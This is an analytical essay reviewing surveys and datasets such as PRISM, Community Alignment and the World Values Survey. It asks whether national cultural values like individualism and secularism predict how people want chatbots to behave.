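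How the researchers picked the answers could have muted national differences further. They favored sets in which the answers were clearly distinct but seemed equally plausible, and an answer that half of a country would find offensive is unlikely to meet that standard. And because all the answers came from Llama, participants were choosing between one model's versions of tradition and self-expression. A religious Brazilian, for example, may not recognize her own values in productivity advice about discipline and a strong work ethic.

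If the topics were too ordinary, value scores could still predict how people want a chatbot to handle questions about religion or abortion, but they would be useless for most daily requests. If the answers were badly matched to the values, we can learn little from the survey even about daily requests. A follow-up could distinguish these explanations by asking people the map's ten questions and giving them both everyday and religious prompts, with chatbot answers written by people from each country. If people's responses to the ten questions predicted their choices on the religious prompts but not the everyday ones, that would strongly support the researchers' explanation.

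### The default answer

The survey did find one large difference between countries, which was how often people chose the default answer.

| Country | Choices that went to the default |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The researchers describe Llama's default answers as generally secular-rational or self-expressive. Americans may like such answers much more than Indians do, and this difference may not have shown up in the main analysis because it left out the default.

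In principle it could have. Suppose the remaining choices average 0.5 in both countries, as they roughly appear to in the plots. The two countries then have the same average when default choices are left out. If every default choice instead counts as a 1, the American average becomes 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.81, and the Indian average becomes 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.68. That gap of 0.13 is far larger than sampling error could produce.

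However, a default choice can't simply count as a 1. In the published list, the default is labeled secular-rational on at least 13 of the 18 prompts about traditional values, but self-expression on only 4 of the 24 about survival values. On the other 20, it is labeled balanced, survival or something from another dimension, or has no label. When the researchers plotted the scores with default choices included, they reported a tilt toward self-expression and a balanced spread on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. The shares in the table can't be placed on the map until it is clear how to code the default answers.

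People could also have preferred the default for reasons unrelated to values. The default usually just answers the question, while the researchers deliberately slanted two of its three competitors. Americans read the text in the original English, whereas most other participants read a translation. Comparing Indians who read English with those who read Hindi would give some idea of the effect of language, although the two groups chose their language and probably differ in education.

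Inattention is another possible explanation, because people who click at random pick the default 25% of the time. If attentive people everywhere chose the default as often as Americans did, 28% of French participants would have to click at random to bring France's share down to 51%, which is conceivable. In India the figure would be 72%, too many to be plausible. So something else separates India from the United States, perhaps experience with chatbots or a taste for longer and warmer replies. With only five countries, many such explanations fit equally well.

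### When all the options lean the same way

People in this survey could at least choose alternatives to the default answers. In most datasets of this kind, people choose between several default answers from one model or a few, and these may all express similar values.

The researchers give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 20% in another want the reply to mention faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, people in both countries can only choose by tone or length, and their choices will look the same.

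To see how common this is, the researchers had 21 language models answer the survey's prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each reply was more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer. On answers the researchers had labeled by hand, its accuracy was 80–84% for the secular-rational dimension and 88–91% for the self-expressive one. In English, the 21 models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expressive quadrant. The researchers calculate that this range covers only 41% of people's own scores, but the figure is rough because each person's score is based on few answers. The models' scores were somewhat more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

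When a model wrote four separate replies to the same prompt, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases and at least one was survival-oriented in 30%, on average across the models. In the example of the grieving user, a reply mentioning faith would therefore be available only 15% of the time. People in the first country would choose it in 10.5% of all cases (70% of 15%) and people in the second in 3% (20% of 15%). The true gap of 50 percentage points would appear as a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

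To fix this, the researchers asked a model to write all four replies at once and to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53%. In the example, the gap between the two countries would now appear as 30 points.

A further experiment showed that drawing the replies from many different models helps much less. It used the prompts from PRISM, a dataset of preferences that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Meta researchers replaced the human participants with a GPT-4o judge that always favored the most traditional reply, and trained a small Llama model on its choices. If those choices contained enough information about which replies the judge favored, the trained model should have become more traditional than the original.

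| Where the candidate replies came from | How often the trained model was more traditional than the original |
|---|---|
| One model, separate replies | 49% |
| 21 models (the original PRISM replies) | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse replies | 81% |

With no change, the figure would be 50%. The researchers made the judge's taste as consistent as they could, but it barely showed in the results when the replies were too alike. The figures are for one training method and one model size, but the deliberately varied replies also did better in nearly all the other combinations the researchers tried. So if people from different countries choose between ordinary chatbot replies in a study and the countries look similar, that is only weak evidence that their preferences are similar.

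### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers then used deliberately varied replies to collect a much larger set of choices from people in the same five countries. The 2025 version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* described almost 200,000 comparisons. After a second round of collection that fall, the dataset contained 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. For 44% of them, people also explained their choice in their own words.

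An analyst could use the dataset to answer some of the questions the survey left open. The median participant made 67 comparisons, enough to distinguish stable personal tastes from chance far better than with two or three. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so the analyst could also measure how much people disagree about the same replies. But the replies aren't labeled by the values they express, so someone would first have to decide which reply in each set is more traditional.

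Participants also wrote many of the prompts themselves. In the survey, everyone judged answers to somebody else's request, and people may apply different standards to answers to their own questions. The dataset's instructions encouraged participants to raise something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. This brought in the subjects that the survey lacked, but people in different countries asked different things, so their choices are not directly comparable. Choices on the prompts that the researchers supplied are comparable, but the instructions for generating those prompts ruled out politics, human rights and several other sensitive topics. They did not rule out religion or morality, and one category included philosophical concepts, so an analyst could check whether people in different countries judged answers to the same religious or moral question.

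The participants are also less representative than YouGov's. The instructions were in English, so everyone had to know some English. In India, 69% of participants were men and 74% were between 18 and 34. In France, half had at least some graduate education. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it on education. Younger, highly educated English speakers from different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, which would again make the countries look more similar than they are.

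## Do the instructions people write for chatbots vary by cultural region?

PRISM, the dataset whose prompts the Meta researchers reused, includes 1,500 short instructions in which people described in their own words how a chatbot should behave. The instructions differ somewhat by cultural region. But the value maps wouldn't predict most of these differences, and the one that fits them best depends on about ten people.

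### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants imagined instructing an AI and described the traits it should show in every task and anything they didn't want to see. Most then held about six conversations. At the start of each, up to four of 21 models answered the participant's message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

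The participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 23 countries had one participant each. In most regions outside Europe, one or two countries account for most of the participants.

| Region of birth | Participants | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Europe without the UK | 313 | No country above 19 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico 69, Chile 63 |
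| Africa | 118 | South Africa 91, Nigeria 19 |
| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea 9 each |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel 47 |

Half of the participants were not religious, and only 31 were Muslim. The sample therefore barely covers the strongly traditional part of the Inglehart–Welzel map, where Jordan and Ghana are. Three participants were born in Ghana and none in Jordan.

### Regional differences in the conversations

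Kirk and colleagues looked for regional differences in the topics people discussed with chatbots and the models they liked. Americans raised abortion more often than participants from any other region. This difference in topics doesn't show how people want a chatbot to respond.

The ratings are closer to a preference about behavior. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asians, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. However, these are the largest of many shifts, and the researchers found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants vary a lot by chance. The Asian ranking comes from at most 60 people. Even a reliable shift would be hard to interpret, because the models differ in style, accuracy and how often they refuse.

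Survey participants rated how important various qualities are in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with broad agreement. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged only 54, and the ratings varied widely. If many people don't much care whether a chatbot shares their values, differences in values between countries may produce only weak differences in what people ask of it.

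### What people asked for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the 1,500 instructions by the values they express. They adapted an existing list that combines the values in Schwartz's circle with categories for usability and human-likeness. One researcher read every instruction and marked each value as wanted, unwanted, mixed or absent.

| What people wanted from the AI | Share of participants | Place in Schwartz's circle |
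|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | None (added category) |
| Kindness and support | 23% | Benevolence |
| Usefulness | 22% | None |
| Politeness | 22% | Conformity |
| Keeping people safe | 21% | Security |
| Being easy to understand | 19% | None |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% | None |
| Customization | 12% | None |
| Equality and fairness | 12% | Universalism |
| Presenting diverse viewpoints | 10% | Stimulation, in this scheme |

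The most common request thus falls outside Schwartz's theory. Most people wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who elaborated wanted different things. Some wanted sources backed by expert consensus, others wanted all sides presented so that they could judge for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. A chatbot that always defers to expert consensus would satisfy the first group and annoy the third.

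The coding is only moderately reliable. A second person independently coded a tenth of the instructions, and the two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each coder found a given value in 20% of the instructions, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that the second coder found it in only about 59% of the instructions where the first did. If such disagreements are random, they mostly make regional differences look smaller, so the analysis could easily miss a real one.

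### The values almost nobody mentioned

Many of Schwartz's values hardly appear in the instructions. One person wanted the AI to have authority, and one wanted it to honor elders. Two people mentioned spiritual life, one for it and one against. Two wanted loyalty, and five wanted devotion to tradition. Nobody mentioned democracy, forgiveness, a sense of belonging or meaning in life.

The scheme applies each value to the AI's own character, so "authority" means that the AI is in charge and "wealth" means that it earns money for its developers. A person who respects authority has no reason to want a chatbot in charge, but might well want an obedient one, as 5% of participants did. The results therefore don't show that authority is irrelevant to how people want AI to behave. Belonging and self-respect are equally odd things to ask of software. The framework fits badly as a description of the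 AI, but a person's own values could still predict what they ask for.

For religion and respect for elders, lack of prompting is a more plausible explanation. The question gave professional help and storytelling as examples, and people had room for only a few sentences, so they probably wrote about whatever came to mind first. When the same participants were later invited to discuss something important to them, with religion among the examples, religion and spirituality became a significantly more common topic. Prompting about culture has a similar effect. Nigerians surveyed for *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) often named cultural events, including the Osun-Osogbo festival, which honors a Yoruba goddess.

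The coding also obscures some religious requests. One participant asked for responses that match their religious viewpoints, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give as an example of customization. They count it the same way as a request for Gen Z slang.

PRISM participants also wrote a short description of their own values and guiding principles. An analyst could code these descriptions and the instructions to see whether people who describe themselves as religious or traditional write different instructions from everyone else. This would test the link between values and instructions for individuals, but not for countries.

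### The regional effects

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale divided participants into nine cultural regions and used regressions to compare how often people in each region made a given request, holding characteristics such as age, gender and education constant. A coefficient of 0.192 means that the request was 19.2 percentage points more common than in the comparison group, usually several other regions combined.

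| Region | Request | Coefficient | p-value | Fit with the value maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −0.133 | 0.009 | No clear prediction |
| Germanic Europe | Prudence | +0.214 | < 0.001 | Weak |
| Nordic countries | Customization | +0.192 | < 0.001 | Good |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Customization | +0.087 | 0.040 | Poor |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Diverse viewpoints | −0.080 | 0.020 | Mixed |

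**Latin America.** Despite its name, the secular-rational axis doesn't measure respect for facts, so a region's being traditional is not a good reason to expect fewer requests for truthfulness there. The pattern across regions is not convincing either. Sub-Saharan Africa is also mostly on the traditional side, but its drop in these requests was about half as large as Latin America's and could easily be chance.

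**Germanic Europe.** The closest value dimension to prudence is Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, but people uncomfortable with ambiguity might want a chatbot either to flag its doubts or to give a definite answer. If they want it to flag its doubts, Latin Americans should ask for prudence at least as often as Germans, because Hofstede gave Mexico and Chile higher scores than Germany. Yet the estimated increase for Latin Americans was only 0.07 and was not significant. The researchers suggest a different explanation, a German tradition of skepticism about machines, which would be an attitude toward technology rather than an established value dimension. This explanation would also fit a result in their appendix that, among participants who mentioned human-likeness, those from Germanic Europe were much less likely to want it, although that result probably involves fewer than ten people.

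The **Nordic countries** match the map best. They are near its self-expression end, and a chatbot that adapts to each user leaves more choices to the individual. But PRISM has only about 50 Nordic participants, so 19 percentage points is about ten people. Customization was also one of the categories the two coders interpreted differently. It covers personalization, age-appropriate modes, and different behavior in professional and casual settings, and the question had suggested the last of these.

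People in Central and Eastern Europe also asked for customization more often, although most countries there are much closer to the survival end of the map than the Nordic countries are. Self-expression therefore can't explain both results. Both regions are largely secular, but if secular values explained the results, Germanic Europe should show the same effect, and it doesn't.

**Sub-Saharan Africa.** Fewer requests for diverse viewpoints would fit the region's position on the survival side of the map, where people are less tolerant on average. But participants from the region asked somewhat more often for equality and fairness (+0.07, p = 0.058), a category that includes requests for an inclusive AI with multicultural understanding. The results for the two categories closest to tolerance therefore differ in direction. Participants from the region were also less likely to object to an AI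 that takes sides or tries to influence users (−0.09, p = 0.032). This might be related to respect for authority, but more than three-quarters of the region's participants were born in South Africa, so the result may be weak evidence about the rest of the continent.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these regressions as exploratory, meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. They compared eight regions against a ninth on 14 kinds of request, which makes up to 112 regional comparisons. Five or six of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the appendix lists seven that are. It also gives p = 0.051, just short of significance, for both customization in Central and Eastern Europe and diverse viewpoints in sub-Saharan Africa. Only the Germanic and Nordic results in the table would remain significant after a standard correction for 112 comparisons.

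The most relevant null result is that support for guardrails, the rules that make a chatbot refuse or soften an answer, did not differ significantly between the English-speaking countries and any other region. Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them, and the rest had mixed views. With so few people, the regional estimates are very imprecise. For Latin America, the data are compatible with support anywhere from 50 percentage points lower to 24 points higher than in the English-speaking countries.

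Some gaps by gender and education were about as large as the Latin American one, so region was not an unusually strong predictor. Men were 12.5 points less likely than other participants to ask for kindness and support, and people with a graduate degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness.

### One label, different wishes

Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) explored people's wishes in more depth in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, holding workshops with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Small groups chose education, public services or the arts and discussed the future role of generative AI there for several hours. They mapped what could go well or badly, and worked backward from a future they wanted to the steps needed to reach it.

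Accessibility was the main theme in all three countries, which in education meant that AI should make knowledge available to everyone. Nigerian groups wanted students and teachers to get better results from their schools despite the system's limitations. Japanese and German groups wanted lessons adapted to each learner's needs and pace.

The groups also differed on what would make AI itself accessible. Groups in Nigeria stressed affordable tools, reliable internet connections and teachers who know how to use AI. Groups in Japan and Germany focused on people having the digital skills to use it well. If a survey asked only whether AI should be accessible, people in all three countries would probably say yes, and their answers wouldn't show these differences.

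The researchers in each country coded their own workshops and then agreed on common labels, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the labeling. Participants didn't necessarily use the word "accessibility". The samples were also small and well educated, and Hohendanner and colleagues don't claim that the samples represent the three countries.

Value dimensions are not needed to explain these differences. Nigerians may have stressed cost and connectivity because both are practical obstacles there. Individualism could explain the German interest in personalized lessons, but the Japanese groups wanted them too, and Japan scores well below Germany on Hofstede's individualism index. The researchers connect the Japanese interest to a public debate about personalizing education, which is part of the government's plans for digital transformation. To test whether values also matter, a survey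 would have to replace the broad word with specific choices, such as a basic tutor that works on a cheap phone or a more expensive one that adapts to each student.

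## Does individualism predict what people want from an AI?

If individualism shapes what people want from an AI, people in individualist cultures should want to control it and keep it at a distance, because they see themselves as separate from their surroundings and expect to act on them. People in collectivist cultures should care less about control and want more of a connection with the AI, because they see themselves as connected to other people and perhaps to objects.

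Testing whether individualism predicts what people want from an AI requires measuring both, ideally in the same people. If a study shows only that Chinese and American respondents answer differently, the difference could have many explanations, including language, income and experience with AI.

### Control and connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this prediction in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They used two concepts from cultural psychology that resemble individualism and collectivism. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their environment and want to shape it, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to it and adjust to it. Ge and colleagues expected European Americans to favor the independent model, Chinese people to favor the interdependent one, and African Americans to combine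 the two.

A pilot study checked this assumption. The researchers thought existing questionnaires on individualism didn't capture the relation between a person and the environment, including other people and social norms as well as physical objects. So they drew seven pictures with arrows between the two, ranging from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), and asked people to choose the ideal. The average was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese respondents. The difference between the two American groups was not significant.

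For the main study, the researchers recruited a new group of people and analyzed the answers of the 348 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about one imagined future AI, such as one that manages a home, helps a team work together or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected to it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, in which one AI had more capacity to influence people than the other.

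| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

European Americans and Chinese respondents differed in the predicted direction on every measure. Cultural group explained 5% of the variation in ratings for control, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine descriptions combined. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale, so saying that collectivist publics don't mind giving it up overstates the difference.

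European Americans rated control 1.60 points above connection and African Americans rated it 0.95 points above, while Chinese respondents rated the two almost equally. A habit of giving everything higher ratings wouldn't alone explain these differences, because it would have raised Chinese respondents' ratings of control too. The Chinese sample was younger and included more men, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

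It is less clear that models of the self explain the differences. The people who chose between the pictures were not the ones who answered the questions about AI, so the researchers couldn't check whether individuals with a more interdependent view want more connection. Their numbers still allow a rough estimate. European Americans and Chinese respondents differed by about 0.67 standard deviations on the pictures and 1.16 on the importance of connection. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the difference in self-models would account for 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the difference in connection. Even a perfect correlation would leave about 40% unexplained. A single picture is a crude measure, so the true contribution could be larger, but other causes are probably involved.

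Ge and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups can be explained by a third variable. Ratings of control and connection accounted for about 44% of the difference in how much influence people wanted the AI to have. But those ratings also measure what people want from AI, so the analysis links one preference to another and doesn't test whether either comes from how people see themselves.

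The African American sample makes the study more informative than a comparison of two countries. Its members lived in the same country as the European Americans and answered in the same language on the same survey platform, yet they placed significantly more importance on connection. National differences in government or media therefore can't be the whole explanation. Their answers also fell between those of the other groups, as predicted. However, three groups can be ordered in only six ways, so the predicted order would appear by chance one time in six, and the measures are too closely related to count as independent confirmations. The pilot also did not find a clear difference in self-models between the two American groups, although that difference was supposed to explain why they valued connection differently.

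It is also uncertain how far the results apply to chatbots. Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) lists its deliberately broad definition of AI as a limitation. Someone may like the idea of a household AI with feelings but be put off when a chatbot says it is sad.

### Friendly chatbots in East Asia and the West

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, studied people's attitudes to bonding with chatbots. They first surveyed 675 university students in Canada. Compared with students of European background, those of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative to talking to a human, and were less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else forming a social connection with a chatbot. A second study covered 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese participants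 were again more positive than Americans, according to *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025).

These are attitudes toward AI rather than preferences about its behavior, although they are close to the wish for connection that Ge and colleagues measured. Expecting to enjoy talking to a chatbot doesn't show whether a person wants it to remember birthdays, express affection or remind users that it is a machine.

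Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that aren't human, best accounted for the difference. Chinese participants anthropomorphized technology the most, followed by Japanese participants and then Americans. The researchers connect this to the history of animistic religions in East Asia, in which objects can have spirits. Exposure to advanced technology did not fully explain the difference on its own. Similarly, in the ten-country chatbot experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people found the chatbot about equally humanlike whether they had used AI a lot or only a little.

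Folk, Wu and Heine did not include individualism among the explanations they measured. It could still matter if it works through anthropomorphism, because people who feel connected to their surroundings may find it easier to see a mind in a machine. Hofstede scored the United States highest of the three countries on individualism, Japan in the middle and China lowest. Their order on anthropomorphism is the reverse, so comparing the countries can't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to measure both in the same people and check whether individualism still predicts attitudes among those who anthropomorphize technology to the same degree.

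Ge and colleagues argue that the concept of anthropomorphism comes largely from cultures that put humans at the center, and that people elsewhere may think of an AI as active and alive without comparing it to a human. If so, a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire would miss part of what makes these people open to connecting with an AI.

In the Canadian study, students of East Asian background who were born outside Canada expected to enjoy the conversation more than those born in Canada. This suggests that attitudes depend partly on where people grow up, not only on their family background. It doesn't show that individualism is the reason, since children who grow up in Canada also encounter different religions, languages and technology.

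### Autonomy as a product feature

If individualists value control, they should favor AI systems that respect users' autonomy. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* provides data on this from a survey in four countries, in which participants chose between pairs of AI systems for medical care, bank loans or education. Each system had four features drawn at random from eleven ethical principles, and each person made eleven choices. A statistical model then used these choices to give each principle a weight, which is higher the more the principle's presence made people choose a system.

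Two of the principles relate to individualism. The description of "freedom and autonomy" included respect for free expression, active consent and protection from manipulation, while that of "solidarity" included support for social cohesion, workers' rights and the social safety net. The table compares the weights with Hofstede's scores. Differences are from the four-country average.

| Country | Individualism score | Autonomy, difference from average | Rank of autonomy among the 11 principles | Solidarity, difference from average |
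|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | +0.067 | 5th or 6th | +0.028 |
| Australia | 90 | +0.041 | 9th | −0.038 |
| Germany | 67 | −0.033 | 9th | −0.011 |
| China | 20 | −0.075 | 11th | +0.020 |

(The study's published weights for China appear to add the Chinese differences to the German weights instead of the average. The ranks above correct for this. In the United States, autonomy and responsibility are almost tied for 5th place.)

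The four countries rank in the same order on their weights for autonomy as on their individualism scores. The correlation is 0.93, but with only four countries it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. Only the Chinese difference is significant by itself.

Besides autonomy, Chinese participants also gave significantly less weight to privacy, fairness, trust, responsibility and the avoidance of harm. They may have cared less about the listed principles in general, or chosen less consistently, and either would shrink most of the weights at once. Comparing ranks within each country partly avoids this problem, and autonomy still comes last in China. But the lowest Chinese weights are so close together that their order could easily be due to chance. Any principle that Chinese participants weighted much lower than participants elsewhere did would also tend to correlate highly with individualism.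 Privacy's correlation is 0.92, almost the same as autonomy's, though privacy could also be seen as an individualist concern.

Solidarity was among the least valued principles in all four countries, with no significant differences between them. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because collectivism in Hofstede's sense means loyalty to one's own group, such as an extended family, and has little to do with workers' rights or a welfare state.

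The researchers didn't measure participants' individualism. They attribute the differences between the four countries to culture, but the countries also have different privacy laws, and the Chinese participants came from a different survey platform.

### Emotional support from language models

If people in individualist countries want to keep AI at a distance, we would expect them to be reluctant to confide in it. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries about using language models for emotional support, such as managing stress or reflecting on feelings.

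| Country | Individualism score (Hofstede) | Have used AI for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 59% |
| Netherlands | 80 | 21% |
| Italy | 76 | 29% |
| France | 71 | 20% |
| Germany | 67 | 25% |
| Spain | 51 | 49% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.01. Spain, the least individualist of the seven countries, has the second-highest rate of use, which fits the prediction, but the United Kingdom has the highest. Among people who had used AI this way, the British and Americans were also the most positive about its benefits and trustworthiness and the most inclined to use it. Dutch users were the least positive, even though the Netherlands has the third-highest individualism score.

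This is not strong evidence against the prediction, because all seven countries are in the upper half of Hofstede's individualism scale. The survey could have missed a large difference between them and less individualist countries such as Indonesia or Guatemala. It also measured use and perceptions rather than preferences, and a person can use a chatbot for support while wishing it were less friendly.

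The results show that the prediction is ambiguous, because individualism could increase the use of chatbots for support while reducing the wish for them to act like friends. Individualists, in Hofstede's definition, believe that adults should look after themselves, so they might turn to a chatbot to avoid relying on other people. Participants rated constant availability as the greatest benefit (4.26 out of 5), followed by low cost (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of human judgment (4.10), all of which would appeal to someone who wants to cope alone. A person with a large and supportive family might have less need of a chatbot, even if they are comfortable with the idea. A survey would therefore have to ask separately whether people use chatbots for support and whether they want them to act like friends.

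Amat-Lefort and colleagues did not measure individualism, and they suggest more practical explanations. British patients can wait a long time for mental health care, and language models may work better in English. After accounting for age, social status and other characteristics, country explained only 4–6% of the remaining variation in users' perceptions. Even a value score that perfectly predicted every national average would therefore be of very little help in predicting an individual user's perceptions.

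### Do individualist countries put personal preferences first?

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, compared people's answers with individualism scores, as the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars had done. Most of their paper is about how language models handle conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. The researchers did not ask the human participants about AI, so the answers don't show what people want from those models.

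Two hundred people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States read about everyday situations. In one, a dinner guest in Ukraine prefers to leave some food on the plate, although the polite thing is to finish it and compliment the host. Participants said whether they would follow the norm or the personal preference in the guest's place, and which of the two most people would consider appropriate.

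| Country | Individualism score | Would follow the preference | Consider the preference appropriate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 38 | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 48 | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| South Africa | 65 | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 91 | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |

Brazilians followed their own preferences most often and Americans least, whereas a simple theory of individualism would predict that Americans and Britons would do so most. The correlation between individualism scores and people's own choices is −0.69, the opposite of the expected direction, but with five countries it would need a magnitude of 0.88 to be significant. Borah and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two answers doesn't closely match individualism either. They suggest that people often choose to be polite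 or helpful even when they don't think they have to be.

This casts some doubt on the prediction's assumption that people in individualist countries put their own preferences first in daily life. The doubt is limited because many of the situations were set in countries other than the participant's own, and the setting predicted answers better than the participant's home country did. An American who finishes the plate in Ukraine may be following a rule about being a good guest, which is little evidence of American values. Many of the preferences were also trivial, and a language model had written them.

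Even a firm result about manners wouldn't show how people want an AI to behave. A Brazilian who plans to leave food on the plate may want a chatbot to mention that the host could take offense. An Indian who would finish the food may want the chatbot to explain the custom and leave the decision to the user. The researchers could find out by adding a third question about the same situations, on whether a chatbot should recommend the norm, support the preference or describe both without taking sides. If participants also filled in an individualism questionnaire, the answers would show whether individualists want different advice from a chatbot than more collectivist people in the same country do.

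## Do secular and religious publics differ in how they judge AI?

The Inglehart–Welzel map has an axis for secularism, and several large surveys let researchers compare secular and religious publics. These surveys measure attitudes toward AI, such as whether people think it is good for humanity, or which roles people would accept an AI in. They can show whether the two publics disagree about AI at all, but they contain almost nothing about how people want a chatbot to behave.

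Questions about which roles are acceptable for AI come a little closer to measuring preferences about its behavior. Someone who would never accept a diagnosis from an AI is ruling out a behavior, and a developer could respond by having the chatbot refer medical questions to a doctor. But the developer couldn't tell from that answer what the chatbot should say when a user asks about contraception.

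Attitudes toward AI also depend heavily on the survey question. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern in a Gallup survey of 37 countries, although Western countries were very worried. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published five days earlier, reported that people in a Pew Research Center survey, also of 37 countries, were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality. Both findings can be right, because a person can expect AI to do good overall and still destroy jobs. So a claim that secular publics are more negative about AI means little without the question they were asked.

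### Grouping countries by their values

The most direct comparison is *Conditional Values*, in which Flanders and Nungsari analyzed provisional data on 40,960 respondents in 24 countries from the eighth round of the World Values Survey. Interviewers asked them whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one of the two answers, 57.4% said good.

The researchers grouped the countries without using any answers about AI. If they had used them, the groups would have differed in their view of AI by construction. They proceeded in three steps:

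1. Sort the respondents into eleven profiles of people with similar values and social positions, based on 243 survey items. Items that would give away the country, such as language and ethnicity, were left out along with the AI question.
2. Describe each country by the share of its people in each profile and by its average position on eleven themes. The themes include secular reasoning, personal choice in matters such as sex and marriage, and optimism about science.
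3. Put the countries with the most similar descriptions together.

This produced three groups.

| Group | Countries | Say AI is good for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |

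The religious-traditional group in the table is the most favorable to AI, followed by the secular group and then the mixed group. If either religion or secularism made publics suspicious of AI, the mixed group should fall between the other two.

The gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. Suppose countries within a group typically lie 10 points from the group's average. The standard error would then be 5 points for an average of four countries and about 3 for an average of ten. The 4.7-point gap between the religious-traditional and secular groups would be smaller than its standard error of about 6. The data therefore don't show that religious countries like AI more, but they make it unlikely that religious countries are much more hostile to it, at least among people who gave an opinion.

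The eleven profiles of individuals also show no consistent difference between secular and religious people. The profile most favorable to AI, at 62.2%, consists of secular people who are liberal about private life and have little confidence in institutions or the media. Another highly secular profile, more cosmopolitan in outlook, is at only 54.1%. Three religious profiles are between 60% and 61%, while a fourth has the lowest share, at 49.1%. A person's profile explains just 0.7% of the variation in opinions on AI.

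These results don't directly test the map, because Flanders and Nungsari used their own themes. Their measure of secular reasoning combines 22 questions about religious authority and inherited family or moral obligations, while the map's traditional versus secular-rational axis has only five indicators, including national pride. Researchers could easily use the same survey to calculate the correlation between countries' positions on that axis and their opinions of AI. With 24 countries, the correlation would have to exceed 0.40 to be significant.

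### Why optimism about science predicts better

The best predictor of a favorable view of AI was whether people think science and technology make the world better or worse. Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model on 287 survey items to distinguish people who consider AI good from those who consider it bad. Given one person from each group, the model correctly identified which was which 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, the figure was 74.7%. The drop is small because other answers carry some of the same information, but no other question contributed nearly as much.

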